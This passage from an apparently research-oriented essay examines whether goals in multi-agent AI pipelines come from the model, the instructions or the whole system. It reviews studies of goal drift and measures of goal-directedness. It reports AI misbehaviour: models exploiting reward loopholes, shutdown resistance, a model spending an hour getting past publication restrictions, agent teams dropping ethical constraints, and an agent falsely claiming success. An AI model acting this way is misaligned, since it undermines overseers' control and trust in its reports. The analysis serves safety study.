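Research on groups of agents also shows how much the model matters. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that levels of cooperation in simulated groups differed between models, and even between variants of the same base model. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure while holding prompts, tools and computing budgets constant. A single agent's performance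 was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would do better. But this finding concerns success at tasks, and a model can be decisive for that without being the source of every goal.

### Can a team do what no member would do alone?

If a team does things that the same model refuses or avoids when it works alone, the model can hardly be the whole explanation for the team's behavior. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, on 12 business tasks with ethical risks. The teams did more for the client's business but departed further from the behavior that Anthropic trains its models to show. Human raters who did not know the source of each consulting proposal gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single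 agents.

A supporter of the model view can reply that a trained tendency depends on context. A worker that receives only a cost calculation has no ethical problem to respond to, and the same model working alone would treat that calculation the same way. The team's behavior would then be the sum of what the model does in each context the team creates.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) offers some support for this reply. The study simulated agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. Measurements of single agents predicted how far posts would spread, including the tipping points, but only if the researchers measured each agent's response with its actual number of contacts. This was necessary because two agents that both saw half their contacts share a post could still respond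 differently if one had more contacts.

The reply keeps the goal in the model but weakens the prediction about wiring, since the wiring determines which contexts occur. Shen and colleagues' comparison of two models shows how much this matters. They scored ethics from 0 to 1 and repeated the tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.5:

| Task | Team's score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | Same difference, Opus 4.5 | Effect of the newer model on a single agent |
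|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 |
| Treatment policy for suspected sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 |

For a single agent writing consulting proposals, the newer model raised the ethics score by only 0.066, while using a team lowered it by 0.483. For a team, the newer model raised the score by 0.504 (0.066 + 0.438), about as much as switching to a single agent would have. In the news task, the newer model improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them stayed the same.

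Whether agents worked in a team mattered much more than how the team was organized. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies, roles and connections, and the gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on any of these. They also found no general gap with two OpenAI models, although one scored low on ethics even when working alone and the other struggled to follow the team's procedures.

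The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that wiring hardly matters, but it is weaker evidence that the system as a whole has a goal. The teams were pursuing the business goal the client had set, and they lost a constraint on how to pursue it.

### Persistence as a property of ordinary code

A popular programming technique supports the instruction view. In July 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley published a one-line loop, nicknamed Ralph, that repeatedly feeds the same file of instructions to a programming agent. The usual versions, described in DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*, check the agent's work with an automatic test and stop when the work passes. Huntley's original had no stopping rule, so it would run until someone interrupted it. In *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, Osmani recommends splitting a project into many small tasks and having such a loop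 work through them one at a time.

The system's persistence comes from the loop, just as it came from the manager program in the system built by Zhang and colleagues, and its goal comes from the instruction file. Replacing the model would change neither, though an observer who saw only the results might conclude that the system was determined to finish the program.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, make a similar point about the whole field. Researchers have studied multi-agent systems since the 1980s, and those in that tradition expect agents to act independently, negotiate and reason about one another's intentions. But in most systems built from language models, an orchestrator or a fixed workflow directs the agents, and their interaction is a by-product of the initial instructions. These agents also usually take turns or run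 in parallel, whereas people exchanging emails can act and reply at any time.

La Malfa and colleagues also reviewed more than 60 papers that mention emergent behavior and found that only a few define a clear way to measure it. They asked whether the reported behavior might simply be what powerful general-purpose models do, a possibility that supports the model view as much as the instruction view. They mainly object to loose terminology, and they accept that language models can take the initiative within a task.

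In *What is a Multi-Agent System?* (2025), Ayush Chopra, a doctoral student at MIT, described the same pattern from a programmer's perspective. Chopra writes that most frameworks treat agents as objects that developers build with their own abilities and then call from a workflow, with interaction as an afterthought. In a financial market, by contrast, thousands of local decisions affect one another through prices, and no central planner designs the result.

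In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* (2024), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg proposes a test for distinguishing true multi-agent systems from ordinary function calling. He argues that a true multi-agent system needs agents with private information that lasts from one call to the next and affects what they do. If a programming agent asks a search agent for documentation, and the search agent starts afresh every time, this is ordinary function calling, in which a piece of code receives an input, returns an output and clears its working memory. The search agents in Claude's Research feature fail this test. Workers in Claude Code that keep a memory directory meet at least the requirement that information lasts between calls.

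The instruction view is therefore most convincing for fixed workflows and short-lived workers. It fits Anthropic's bug-hunting swarm less well, because those agents influenced one another through a shared forum and took on specialties that the researchers had not assigned. Even there, the researchers had asked the agents to find security flaws.

Experiments show that a small change in the wording of agents' instructions can affect results more than a large change in how the agents are connected. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of agents searched a grid for high payoffs and could copy their neighbors. One sentence about how to start changed the group's payoff more than three times as much as the full range of network layouts did. All the agents ran the same model, so the study does not show whether wording also matters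 more than the choice of model.

### When the system pursues something nobody asked for

The instruction view has the most difficulty explaining behavior that no instruction mentions. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models in four games that each contained a loophole. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes for reward, although nobody had told them to. The behavior came from the reward, and a user who later gave such a model an innocent task would not be asking it to exploit anything.

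One answer is that instructions are always incomplete, so a system has to guess what its user would accept. If so, clearer instructions should end the behavior. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a test of this on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had appeared to resist shutdown in an earlier experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task, and the resistance disappeared once the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority. But wording is not the only influence, because the thirteen models tested in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also differed substantially in their behavior on the same task.

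A case from OpenAI's internal tests separates the influence of the instructions from that of the trained model. The user told a model to post its results only in an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to publish theirs. The model followed the benchmark's text and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that prevented publication. Earlier models gave up on that step. The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to publish, but not why it continued when earlier models stopped.

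La Malfa and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes in a system told to maximize productivity. An agent might find a way to cheat the measure of productivity, or an entirely different objective might appear. Cheating is unwelcome, but it still relates to the objective that someone supplied. Only a different objective would be hard for the instruction view to explain, and even then an investigator would have to rule out the model's training as its source.

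The model and instruction views are compatible, since an instruction can set the aim while training determines how hard the model pursues it. Together they explain the behavior in most of these examples without assuming that the pipeline as a whole has a goal. They differ on what happens when work is split into smaller tasks. If persistence comes from the model, each worker has little chance to show it in a very short task, though an orchestrator that runs for a long time still can. If persistence comes from the loop, smaller tasks don't affect it as long as the loop continues.

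| | Emergence view | Bounded-task view | Model view | Instruction view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The whole keeps tending toward an outcome after workers are replaced, even if no call states that outcome | Work stops when the assignment or budget runs out | Persistence changes with the model, even in the same loop | Persistence lasts as long as the loop and the saved request, whichever model runs |
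| Obstacles | The whole finds another route that no call was seeking | Workers try alternatives within their limits, then report failure | Individual agents look for ways around, and some models do so far more than others | The system looks for ways around when the request requires or permits it, and clearer wording stops it |
| Resources | The system gathers more than any assignment needs and regains what it loses | Use stays close to the task's needs if developers charge for it | A single agent running the same model gathers a similar excess | The system gathers what the request or the code calls for |
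| Team compared with a single agent | The team shows aims that the single agent lacks, more often as models improve | Separate, limited roles make a team easier to control | The two behave alike if they see the same information | The two behave alike unless handovers lose or change part of the request |
| Finer splitting | Goal-directedness remains in the whole | Goal-directedness falls if every piece has firm limits | It falls in the workers but can remain in a long-running orchestrator | It stays the same while the loop and the request stay the same |

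## How to tell a goal of the whole from the goals of its parts

Observers often can't tell which of the four views explains a pipeline's behavior just by watching it work. A pipeline that regains a lost permission might be following its instructions, running a persistent model, or pursuing an outcome that is not a goal of any individual call. Most existing measures of goal-directedness apply to a single agent. Another measure tests whether a group has structure that its members lack. Each leaves part of the question open, but together they suggest an experiment.

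### How well a goal predicts behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical score. Its main example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The score compares predictions that assume the mouse wants the cheese with random guesses about its moves.

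Wanting cheese does not make a mouse good at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success and, for each level, the most random behavior that would achieve it. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and it uses whichever of these behaviors predicts the mouse best:

MEG(*π*, *U*) = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln *q*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

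Here *π* is the system's actual behavior, *U* is the supposed goal, and *q* is one of the candidate behaviors for that goal. The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the option taken, *s* is what the system could observe beforehand, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best candidate also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because MEG measures how systematically behavior depends on the cheese. A system scores zero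 for any outcome that its decisions cannot affect.

If the goal is unknown, an investigator can try many possible goals and keep the highest score. MEG can also cover a set of decisions, so in principle an investigator could score all the calls in a pipeline against one outcome, such as the system's total access. But the score adds up the evidence from every decision, so a high total might come entirely from one persistent orchestrator.

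The result also depends on which outcomes the investigator measures. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. But the score can be misleadingly low if the investigator doesn't measure the outcome the system pursues.

Two goals can also predict the same behavior. In the earlier example of workers that request slightly too much access, "write better reports" and "hold more access" predict the same requests as long as extra access improves the reports. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's conditions might distinguish true goals from goals that coincide with them. An investigator could offer the workers access that doesn't help with reports and see whether they still request it. So far, MacDermott and colleagues have tried MEG only on small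 grid worlds, and warn that computing it for large systems may be infeasible.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

An agent can miss a goal because it is incapable or because it makes little effort. To separate these explanations, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

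GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the estimated result of full effort. If acting at random produces a 15 cm tower, full effort would produce an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower, its score is 2/3. A weak model can still score 1 with full effort.

The experiments took place in a simulated world of toy blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but its height measurements were noisy. It could measure each block as often as it liked to get a better estimate. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, then used its errors to simulate the tower it was capable of building.

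All eight models tested in early 2025, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, which still stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

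Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly. A model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a certain height, and could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild. This supports the model view, since it suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. However, the tested models are older than those trained specifically for long tasks.

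The measurement result matters for comparisons between teams and single agents. A model may work harder on a subtask when that subtask is its whole assignment, as it is for a worker in a pipeline. A team could therefore be more thorough than a single agent without having any goal that the agent lacks.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Applied to a pipeline, their formula could show how fully the system uses the abilities of its parts for the user's task. It could not detect an outcome that nobody assigned, except perhaps as an unexplained loss of performance.

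### Comparing behavior with what a model represents

Behavior can look aimless because an agent is mistaken about its surroundings. A traveler with a wrong map may take the wrong road while still trying to get home. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small OpenAI model whose internals are open to researchers. The model navigated mazes of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, seeing the entire maze as text and choosing one step at a time.

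The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and trained a small neural network to predict from them what each square contained. The resulting maps were about 70% accurate. They usually placed the model and its destination within two squares of their true positions but showed the walls imprecisely.

On average, 82.5% of the model's steps were optimal on the decoded map. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right on that map. Many apparent failures of goal-directedness may therefore have been reasonable moves based on an inaccurate map. This evidence is limited, because the model's steps fitted the real maze slightly better, at about 87%, and altering the activations changed the model's behavior only when the researchers altered all layers at once. The network could decode a map from the activations, but the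 experiments did not establish that the model used that map to choose its steps.

In one variant the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal steps led toward the key. Something besides the one goal stated in the prompt therefore influenced its route. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

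Decoding a model's activations could help investigators check individual calls in a pipeline for goals that appear in no prompt. But the calls share only text, so there is no common set of activations to decode. If a goal exists only in how the calls interact, an investigator could decode every call correctly and still miss it.

### The objection that goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it, not a property of the system itself.

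Part of their argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese today, or something yellow. Each description can fit what the mouse has done so far, and adding conditions produces more descriptions that fit. Similarly, a pipeline that accumulates access might have the goal of getting access in general, getting access to one database, or protecting against failed searches.

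Their objection is especially relevant to systems of several agents. They imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's behavior depends on what it expects of the other, so the causal diagram contains loops and the standard calculation for one agent no longer works. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but only with assumptions about whether the mice cooperate and what they know. The calculations also grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

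Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a model solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the fact that different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. This is weaker evidence against the maze study, which decoded one model's activations while it was acting rather than comparing the weights of many models.

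The best reply is that an observer's choice of description does not determine whether its predictions come true. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) develops this idea for groups. It counts a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational agent in the group's place, correctly predicts the effects of interventions in the system.

Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of an actor and a critic, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at the reward, but they proved that, in a simple one-step version, the pair behaves like a single agent that maximizes reward. A whole can therefore pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues. The designer chose the reward, however, so the result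 does not show that such a goal can arise without anyone intending it.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country would pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, predicted each country's response as if it were a single agent, and compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed no change. Treating countries as agents reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when each country adopted the median vote, and by 95.0% under a more elaborate voting system called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the same kind of description produced an error 9.3% larger than the baseline's.

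Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that a group is not an agent in any meaningful sense if every part keeps the same policy however the rest of the system works. The proof assumes that the simpler model preserves every difference in information that the group's decision depends on. This suggests checking whether any part of a pipeline works differently when the consequences of its work change.

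Rajcic and Søgaard's objection remains strong against the idea that each system has one true goal and one true score, but it is much weaker against a comparison in which the investigator fixes the outcome in advance and applies the same description to a team and a single agent. They accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions openly. They also recommend simulations that show how persistence and similar patterns develop under changing constraints.

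### Information that only the group carries

Christoph Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a more basic question, whether a group of language-model agents is more than a collection of individuals. Riedl used mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. One bit of information settles a question with two equally likely answers.

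Riedl's "practical criterion" starts with a signal *V* that describes the whole group, such as the size of its error. It compares how well the signal predicts its own future with how well the individual members predict it:

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

*X*ₖ is the state of member *k*. A positive score means that the signal carries more information about its own future than the sum of the members' separate contributions.

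Suppose two workers each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the group signal records whether the bits differ. In each round a program tosses a coin and either flips both bits or leaves both alone. The bits keep changing, but the signal stays fixed:

| Worker A | Worker B | Signal now | Signal next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same | same |
| 0 | 1 | different | different |
| 1 | 0 | different | different |
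| 1 | 1 | same | same |

The four cases are equally likely. Someone who knows the current signal can predict the next one with certainty, which is 1 bit of information. Someone who sees only worker A's bit learns nothing about the next signal, because worker B's bit is equally likely to match A's or not. Seeing only worker B's bit is equally uninformative, so *S* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Researchers use the term "synergy" for information that is available only from several parts together.

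The criterion can also miss structure. If both workers hold a copy of the signal, each predicts its future perfectly and *S* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With ten such workers, the score is −9. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn that such redundancy can make the score negative even when synergy is present. A swarm whose agents all follow the same saved plan might score badly even though they work closely together toward one outcome.

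Riedl used two further criteria. Emergence capacity measures how much two agents' current guesses together reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone. Riedl calculated it for every pair and took the median. The coalition test measures how well three agents together predict the group signal, and whether they do so better than the best pair among them.

### The guessing game

In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses had to match a hidden number. The agents could not communicate, and they did not know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target, so some need to adjust differently from others for the group to succeed.

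Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. It is named after theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think.

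Only about 3.5% of groups passed the practical criterion at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce. Across many groups, however, the corrected scores were above zero with all three prompts. This is evidence of a small average tendency, but it cannot be used to diagnose a particular team. About 32% of groups passed the test of emergence capacity. The rate was 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt.

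The coalition test ranked the prompts differently. Three agents' guesses significantly predicted the group's error only with the theory-of-mind prompt, and even then they were barely more predictive than the best pair's guesses. Agents with this prompt coordinated mainly by aligning with the same group feedback, and they adopted more distinct and stable roles than agents with the other prompts. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both complementary roles and a shared direction.

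Results with other models were mixed. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved the game in at most 14% of runs, while groups running Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen3 solved it in 51% to 75%, depending on the prompt. The larger models generally showed more evidence of synergy, though not on every test. Riedl had reduced each guess to two levels, high or low, but with three levels and a stricter comparison, only the theory-of-mind groups showed significant emergence capacity.

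### Why synergy is not yet a goal

All the prompts told the agents to help their group reach the mystery number, so the goal came from the instructions. The theory-of-mind prompt even suggested how to coordinate. Riedl's study shows that wording can change how a group organizes itself, but it does not show a group choosing an outcome of its own. Groups with the plain prompt had synergy without much coordination. Riedl describes synergy as a structural property that can arise in very simple systems, not as a sign of sophisticated thinking.

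The practical criterion gives the two workers with random bits a perfect score of 1, even though nothing in their system restores the signal after it is disturbed. Suppose the signal is "different" and someone flips only worker A's bit. The signal changes to "same" and stays there, because the program only ever flips both bits or neither. A thermostat does more to maintain an outcome, because it responds when the room gets colder.

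The signal would look like a goal only if the pair restored it after a disturbance. If worker B flipped its own bit whenever worker A's changed unexpectedly, the pair would be maintaining the signal. If someone then froze worker B's bit and the pair restored the signal by changing worker A's, it would also be working around an obstacle. An investigator would still have to check whether a programmer had written that rule into one of the workers.

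Synergy also appears inside individual models. Riedl and Rosas describe research on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. In several language models, pairs of heads in the middle layers together carry a good deal of information that neither head carries alone. Synergy therefore cannot distinguish a pipeline from the model that each call runs. Riedl and Rosas add that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to measure or over what period, so researchers have to justify these choices separately.

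### A practical test for a pipeline

An experiment that combines these ideas needs an outcome chosen in advance, such as the number of permissions a system holds beyond what its task requires. If the investigator chose the outcome afterwards, almost any accumulation could be mistaken for a goal.

The investigator then gives the same task to a single agent and to a team running the same model, as Shen and colleagues did in their study of AI organizations. Both get the same tools and the same total number of tokens, so that the team gets no extra attempts. In an additional run, the investigator can give the single agent the team's subtasks one at a time. Everitt and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could make the agent more thorough, so any remaining difference would be more likely to come from how the team's members interact.

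Next, the investigator varies the obstacles the team faces. Suppose the team has accumulated access to a database that the task does not require. The investigator withdraws that access in some runs, makes requests harder in others, and in the rest replaces the worker that made most of the requests. If the team ends up with about the same amount of unneeded access in all three cases, by different routes, then the hypothesis that it seeks access has correctly predicted a new result. The investigator should also include runs in which extra access makes the reports worse, to distinguish a tendency to gain access from a tendency to do the task well.

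Finally, the investigator looks for aims stated in each call's instructions, messages and visible reasoning. If the orchestrator writes "get the database access back", that aim belongs to the orchestrator's call, even if it appears nowhere in the workers' inputs. The investigator should also check the code for retry rules, such as one that resubmits every refused request.

| Result | Most likely location of the objective |
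|---|---|
| The single agent and the team regain access equally often | The trained model or the user's instruction; rewording the instruction and changing the model can separate them |
| Only the team regains access, and one call states this as its aim | That call |
| Only the team regains access, and it stops when the investigator removes a retry rule | The program that joins the calls |
| Only the team gains access, but it does not recover from a new obstacle | None; the gain is probably a side effect |
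| Only the team regains access, by different routes, and no call or rule aims at it | The joint behavior of the system |

The comparison needs many runs because a model's behavior varies from one attempt to the next. If a team regained access in 12 of 20 runs and a single agent in 9 of 20, the difference could easily be chance. The same proportions in 2,000 runs each would be strong evidence of a real difference.

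Reading the stated aims is the least reliable step. The model in the maze moved toward a useless key although its prompt specified a different goal, and a worker might also have a tendency that does not appear in its messages. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for such tendencies there. Another test is to run each worker alone on the exact contexts it received in the team. If a worker still requests too much access, that behavior does not depend on live interaction with the others. Researchers would still need to explain how the team produced those contexts and whether it would produce them again after a new obstacle.

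## Whether an objective outlasts the calls that serve it

A model call ends after one answer, so a pipeline can pursue an objective for days only if the objective is stored outside the calls. Developers use several kinds of storage, and each new call reads from one or more of them before it acts. The choice of storage affects how easily the objective changes and who can change it.

### Where the objective sits between calls

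A plan file, such as the saved plan in Claude's Research feature, records the objective explicitly. People can easily inspect such a file, but an agent that rewrites it may also change the objective for every later call.

A ticket queue holds pieces of work. A worker takes a ticket such as "make the login page load faster", completes it and takes the next one, perhaps without knowing what the whole project is for. The objective then depends on whoever writes the tickets.

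In a code repository, the objective is partly implicit, because a new agent can infer what work remains from unfinished functions, notes and failing tests. OpenAI has its programming agents gather context themselves from the repository and the usual development tools. It has also shifted almost all code review from humans to other agents. A mistaken aim in the repository could therefore pass many reviews before a person notices it.

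An outer loop, such as Ralph, gives every new session the same instruction file, so the objective doesn't change unless someone edits the file.

### A simple model of handovers

Suppose each call passes the objective to the next in its own words, and each handover keeps it intact with probability 0.98. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the objective survives 50 handovers is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 98% would require each handover to succeed about 99.96% of the time. Even at that rate, failure would be almost certain on a task of a million steps, like one described in a later section.

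If every call reads the original instruction instead of the previous call's version, one call's misreading does not carry over to later calls. About one call in 50 still gets the objective wrong, but this error rate is the same at the fiftieth call as at the first.

Most real pipelines fall between these two cases, because a call reads both the original instruction and the work of earlier calls. Let *c* be the probability that a call corrects an objective that has already gone wrong. The chance *p* that the objective is intact then changes at each handover:

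*p′* = 0.98*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

With *c* = 0, this gives the 36% above. With *c* = 0.1, the chance settles at about 83%, no matter how long the chain gets. A modest ability to correct mistakes can make up for imperfect copying. Experiments on goal drift show that models differ greatly in this ability.

### The loops of 2023 and the failures of early teams

The two best-known early loops, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, preserved the text of their objectives but still strayed from them. BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima published in spring 2023, kept the user's objective in a fixed variable and its tasks in a list. In each cycle, one call carried out the first task, another used the result to write new tasks, and a third put the list in order. AutoGPT, from the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, repeated the user's goals in every prompt and let the model choose the next command, such as a web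 search.

Users often found these programs repeating the same steps or adding tasks faster than they finished them. The model received the objective in every call, but it was poor at working out what earlier calls had achieved and whether the result was good enough to stop.

A far better model did not solve this by itself. Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a web browser, then repeatedly told it to keep going. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) that the agent wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the project and often claimed success when it was far from finished.

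In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied such failures in teams of agents. They collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely examining 150 records, then used a language model to label the full set.

Needless repetition of finished steps, much like the loops of 2023, made up 15.7% of the failures. Wandering from the task accounted for 7.4%, and losing the earlier conversation for 2.8%. Cemri and colleagues also improved results by redesigning systems while keeping the same model, so the model was not the only cause of the failures.

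The taxonomy sorts failures into three groups, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches to places where someone could check a system: the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for deciding that the joint work is complete. A team of agents may preserve its instructions exactly and still stop too early because its completion criteria are poor.

Some of these failures depend on how agents share information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose agents serve different people and keep private information. It finds that lost history, conversation resets and step repetition do not arise when each agent has its own context. Agents with separate contexts can still duplicate one another's work, as happened in a large programming project in 2026.

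### Goal drift in a single long run

An agent can drift from its objective even when every call includes the original instruction. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave a single agent the role of portfolio manager in a simulated investment firm. Its instructions set one objective, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. As the agent bought and sold shares each quarter, it received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue a competing objective, such as profit, but contained no order to change. The instructions and the growing record of the run stayed in its context.

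The main drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions simply stated the objective, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's only objective, and that it should ignore the other one, significantly reduced drift in every case.

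In a harder test, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means to its environmental objective, and had to switch back once the fund's assets passed a set value. Agents drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 quarters. Agents generally did worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

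To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length. Drift fell sharply for almost every model, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then replaced the agent's own earlier answers with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings. The agents seemed to continue whatever pattern was in the record. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

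Rereading the original instruction protects the objective less than the simple model implies, because a call that also reads a long record of past behavior may follow the record instead.

### When a successor inherits a drifted run

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer models. They measured drift from the agent's current holdings, so that an agent could recover fully:

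Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*

*A* is the amount in shares that suit the objective, *M* the amount in shares that do not, and *T* the total budget. An agent with 70 units in suitable shares and 30 in unsuitable ones scores 0.3.

The newer models pursued profit for 30 quarters with almost no drift under pressure alone. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more quarters. This resembles a pipeline in which one worker takes over another's unfinished job.

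In a separate test, each model continued from its own record. After it had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the original instruction to ask for low emissions and did not announce the change. "Thinking" in the table means the model reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | After taking over GPT-4o mini's drifted run | After a change to its own instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the objective | Adopted the new objective |
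| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the objective | Adopted the new objective |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Adopted the new objective |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually identified the objective but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new objective |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Typically took on some drift | Kept the old objective |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identified the objective but pursued it imperfectly | Largely adopted the new objective |
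| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept the old objective |

The last column is the most relevant to persistence. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to pursue profit even though their context no longer contained an instruction to do so. Their own earlier actions were enough to keep them pursuing the old objective.

Menon and colleagues also had models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had spent 32 quarters on a temporary objective. Most of them recognized that the objective was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old environmental shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Explicit wording helped some models. GPT-5-mini, for example, kept fully to its objective only when the instructions stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve it.

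These results come from ten variations of one simulation, and the takeovers under pressure all began from a single drifted run. Most models recovered after the same kind of takeover in a simulated emergency room, where the objective was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones. Only Qwen3-235B still departed noticeably from that objective. The simpler task may have made recovery easier. Outside such experiments, one of OpenAI's agents took over as coordinator from another in July 2026, a case covered in its own section.

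### A C compiler that took two weeks

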